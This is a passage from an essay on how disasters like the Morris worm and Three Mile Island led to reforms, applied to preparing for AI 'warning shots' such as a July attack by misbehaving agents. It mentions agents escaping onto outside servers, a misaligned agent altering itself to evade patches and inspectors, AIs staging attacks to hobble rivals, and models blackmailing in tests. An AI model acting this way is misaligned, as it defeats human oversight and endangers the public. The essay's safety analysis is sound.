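The first lasting response dealt with this confusion. Two staff members at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had helped coordinate the repairs. Communications of the ACM reports that six days later they proposed a round-the-clock team for such emergencies. On 14 November, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University agreed to create the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), according to Claims Journal (2015). It started with five people in a coordination centre and more than 100 specialists on call.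 DARPA (1988) intended it as a model for other computer networks, and many countries later created their own teams.

CERT could recommend repairs but couldn't order anyone to make them. More than a month after the worm appeared, several software companies had reportedly still not fixed the two flaws. That same winter, intruders broke into computers at two research organisations through a third flaw, which had had a repair available since October. One organisation had installed the repair on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders attacked.

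The underlying problem was that companies sold insecure software and customers were slow to fix it. One of the two flaws the worm used was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, and an attacker can use the excess to take control. In July 2001, the Code Red worm used the same kind of flaw to infect more than 350,000 computers in under 14 hours. Six months later, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. In January 2003, the Slammer worm exploited another buffer overflow, although Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier.

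The largest software company therefore made security its priority only after more than 13 years and several worse attacks. CERT was still useful because it helped people respond faster to those later attacks. But a quick, sensible response to an accident can leave its cause in place for years.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

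In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but nobody passed his advice on to Three Mile Island.

In October 1979 a presidential commission concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations, not equipment. In December the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and reports problems found at one plant to all the others. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the end of the 1990s. Stricter government rules probably account for part of the drop.

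INPO addressed the underlying cause more directly than CERT or the trading halts did, since the accident had happened partly because a lesson had not been shared. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies cooperated. Each knew that an accident at any company's plant could turn the public against all of them. Chief executives also saw how their plants compared with others, and the government's nuclear regulator could shut down a plant that ignored its problems.

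AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but they would find it harder to copy INPO. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by telling another company how to run a reactor more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a company trains its best model.

INPO didn't catch everything either. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

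### When disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect policy. He defined a "focusing event" as an event that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He called such events *potential* focusing events because many lead to no change in policy.

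By this definition, the slow rise in agent-run fraud isn't a focusing event. The July attack on Hugging Face fits much better, but the company's staff knew about some of the misbehaviour weeks before the public did. That gave them time to prepare an explanation. Birkland thought officials and companies rarely have that time after a sudden disaster.

Birkland found that earthquakes led to more serious policy debate than hurricanes, which also do enormous damage. Seismologists and engineers were organised and knew which reforms they wanted, whereas few comparable groups pushed for hurricane reforms. Prepared groups can also help bring about reform after an oil spill. After failing for about 14 years to agree on a comprehensive oil-spill law, Congress passed one within 17 months of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* running aground in Alaska in March 1989.

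A change in policy doesn't prove that anyone has learned the right lesson. Birkland later warned that organisations often publish "lessons learned" soon after a disaster to show they are doing something, before anyone can have tested the lessons. A better test is whether the new measure works in the next emergency. The trading halts only partly worked in 2015.

Research on American gun laws gives a rare estimate of how much public attention leads to new laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in that state's legislature over the following year. The laws that passed tended to loosen restrictions where Republicans controlled the legislature, and there was no significant effect on the number of laws where Democrats did. So an event can increase attention without producing a law, or can produce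 one that many of the people it alarmed would oppose.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. He argued that the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely separately. A major change becomes likely when someone brings all three together during a "policy window". A disaster can open a window, but the window usually closes soon because people lose interest or think they have already dealt with the problem.

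Specialists rarely have time to invent a good proposal before the chance for reform passes, so officials tend to choose one that already exists. American markets had used market-wide trading halts since 1988, and the SEC approved a version for single shares only about five weeks after the Flash Crash. The audit trail was probably also under discussion before the crash, since few agencies could draft such a complicated rule in 20 days.

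This makes ready proposals powerful, but it also means the available fixes can determine which problem gets addressed. Extending trading halts was easier than making a rule about how trading programs should behave. In 2026, companies already knew how to build better sandboxes and hire auditors, but nobody had a proven method of training agents to behave well among rivals. Anyone who wants the next incident to improve alignment needs a specific alignment measure ready, such as a requirement to test models alongside other companies' agents before release.

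### Why AI may allow fewer mistakes

People survived each of these failures with plenty of time to try again. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades, and administrators could clean the worm off their computers. The Three Mile Island accident ruined a reactor, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The trading halts that regulators introduced had serious flaws and worked badly in 2015, but regulators had time to improve them in 2017.

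The same approach is much riskier if a failure could be irreversible. Suppose people fix the underlying cause only after five serious failures, and each failure has a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one of the five is irreversible is then about 23%. If the chance per failure is 1%, the total risk is about 5%. The historical record contains only failures that people recovered from, so we can't tell from it which of these figures is closer for AI.

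Unlike Morris's worm or a stuck valve, a misaligned agent might also change itself to get around a patch and learn what inspectors look for. Reactors changed slowly enough that a lesson from 1979 was still useful 20 years later, but an AI company may replace a model before investigators finish studying it.

But AI may be easier to repair in one respect. In 1988, one software company told GAO that it would have to prepare about 12 versions of each patch and didn't know who all its customers were. An AI company that runs its own models can replace a faulty one for every customer at once, though this doesn't apply to open models.

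### Preparing before the event

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post from early 2026, argues that people concerned about AI safety had neglected this kind of preparation. Many of them had long assumed that a dangerous AI would give no useful warning, which would leave nothing to prepare for. The post gives much the same reasons as titotal for doubting this: companies keep replacing their models, AIs have uneven abilities, and progress may be slow.

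The post's main argument is that a warning will probably be ambiguous, so people could respond well or badly, and preparation could determine which. People who decide in advance how they would respond to an event are less likely to be swayed by panic or self-interest when it happens. The post doesn't claim that a warning is likely or that one would be enough.

One critic feared that this would encourage people to exaggerate weak evidence. The critic argued that safety advocates can raise only so many alarms before the public stops listening, so they should set a higher standard for the demonstrations of danger they publicise. The post acknowledges this risk, but preparation can also reduce it, because a group that has said in advance what would count as a serious warning will find it harder to treat every odd result as one.

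Another reader worried that agents could already escape simply by copying their instruction files to a server and opening an account with an AI company, and thought that agents copying themselves across the internet would definitely be a warning shot. Someone else replied that such a warning would be too abstract, and didn't expect the public or politicians to act unless many people died or the economy suffered badly. The July attack, which came later, killed no one but became worldwide news and changed what a company did, although no major new law had followed by December. After the attack, another reader wrote that the safety community might have been better placed if more people had read the post.

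Some supporters of preparation want firmer commitments. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raises the possibility of negotiating agreements in advance that a particular event would trigger action. The market-wide trading halt is an agreement of this kind. Everyone knows beforehand that a 7% fall stops trading, so there is no need to argue about it during a crisis.

But the halt's failure in August 2015 shows how much a halt depends on who measures the event, and how. A similar AI agreement might require companies to stop training if an agent escapes onto outside computers. If only the company could tell whether that had happened, the rule might fail when it was needed. *The AI Safety community*, a post listing projects to prepare for warning shots, points out that the companies most likely to discover a serious incident internally would also suffer most from the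 publicity. An agreement would therefore need outside evaluators who could see the evidence and declare that the event had occurred.

Record-keeping also has to be in place before an accident for investigators to use it, as the SEC discovered after the Flash Crash. An audit trail for AI agents could record what each agent did, on whose behalf, and which model it ran on. It would have to cover every market or network where the agents interact, or it could miss where the trouble started. The SEC's experience suggests that building such a system could take a decade and cost several times the estimate. A more realistic start would be a small version covering agents that make trades or control power supplies.

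An AI equivalent of CERT would be cheaper. It could keep a list of people to call at every major AI and cloud company, run emergency drills, and have a way to send out fixes when the usual channels are down. It would mostly help with containment, but if it also preserved the agents' records, researchers could later study why the agents misbehaved.

Officials also need to prepare. *We Might Get Lucky with AGI Warning Shots. Let's Be Ready* says its writer once opposed talking to governments about advanced AI, fearing they would invest in it and speed it up. Because ChatGPT had already set off a race, the writer now wanted governments to be ready to act quickly after a warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* goes further and supports an immediate halt to more capable general AI, without waiting for a warning. People who disagree about a halt can still agree on whom to call in an emergency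 and which records to keep.

### Waiting for harm, permitting it and staging it

Preparing to learn from an AI accident is compatible with doing everything possible to prevent it, just as a city can train firefighters without wanting a fire. It is much harder to defend waiting for an accident instead of acting, letting a preventable one happen, or causing one on purpose.

Waiting for a disaster appeals to people who feel that nothing else will persuade governments. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes safety advocates who say they "just have to hope for warning shots", and answers that the whole point of their work is to prevent disasters. Birkland's and Kingdon's findings also suggest that a disaster helps mainly those who have already built support and written proposals, so people who only wait will probably waste the opportunity. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the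 website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also expects clearer warnings to help far more if people start preparing now.

The argument for permitting harm compares the lives lost with the lives saved. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people but lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save eight million lives on average. Someone who looked only at these figures might conclude that preventing the accident would be wrong.

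But nobody can know the second figure. The deaths are nearly certain, while the benefit depends on people noticing the accident, blaming the right cause and fixing it in time. A frightened government might speed up a military AI programme instead, which could raise the risk of extinction by just as much. If the two outcomes are equally likely, 1,000 people die for no expected benefit. Many people would object even if the benefit were certain, because the victims never agreed to die so that others could learn.

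Deciding what safety research to do is harder than deciding whether to stand by during an accident. Some safety research makes current AIs less harmful without making future ones safer, and may hide problems that would otherwise serve as a warning. One participant in an online debate thought a researcher has no duty to spend years on such work if she expects it to do more harm than good overall. But he thought anyone who knows of a specific measure that would save lives should take it, and that trying to suppress other people's life-saving research would be ethically dangerous. Another participant distrusted any argument for allowing a small catastrophe for the greater good.

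This distinction is reasonable because people can't do every useful project, but it is easy to abuse. A researcher who wants a warning may be too quick to decide that a safety measure only hides the problem, so she should have to explain how the measure would make a later disaster more likely.

Staging an accident is worse than permitting one, because it adds deception to the harm. If safety advocates staged an attack and were found out, sceptics would also have a good reason to dismiss the next real one. Some people already suspected, wrongly, that OpenAI had invented or exaggerated the July attack for publicity.

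If governments routinely responded to disasters with restrictions, AIs and companies would also have a reason to cause disasters. As titotal pointed out, an AI might arrange an attack so that frightened governments slow down its rivals. A company could also benefit from an accident that got a competitor's product banned. Investigators should therefore ask who gains from the response, and governments should avoid rules that automatically favour whoever seems safe after an attack. The Sarao case shows how long it can take to find someone who profited from a crash.

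Open demonstrations avoid most of these problems. Researchers can show that a model will blackmail or break into computers in a sealed test, and report exactly how they set it up. They can also remove parts of a model's safety training, one at a time, to see what behaviour each part was preventing. People can learn from these experiments without anyone dying, but the July attack and the smaller incidents at other companies all began in tests, so a demonstration needs the same containment as any other dangerous experiment.

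The Morris worm shows the danger of careless demonstrations. Morris wanted to show how poor security was on computer networks, according to the court that upheld his conviction in 1991. He got people's attention, and CERT followed within two weeks. But he had underestimated how fast the worm would multiply, and he could have reported the flaws to the software's maintainers without releasing anything.
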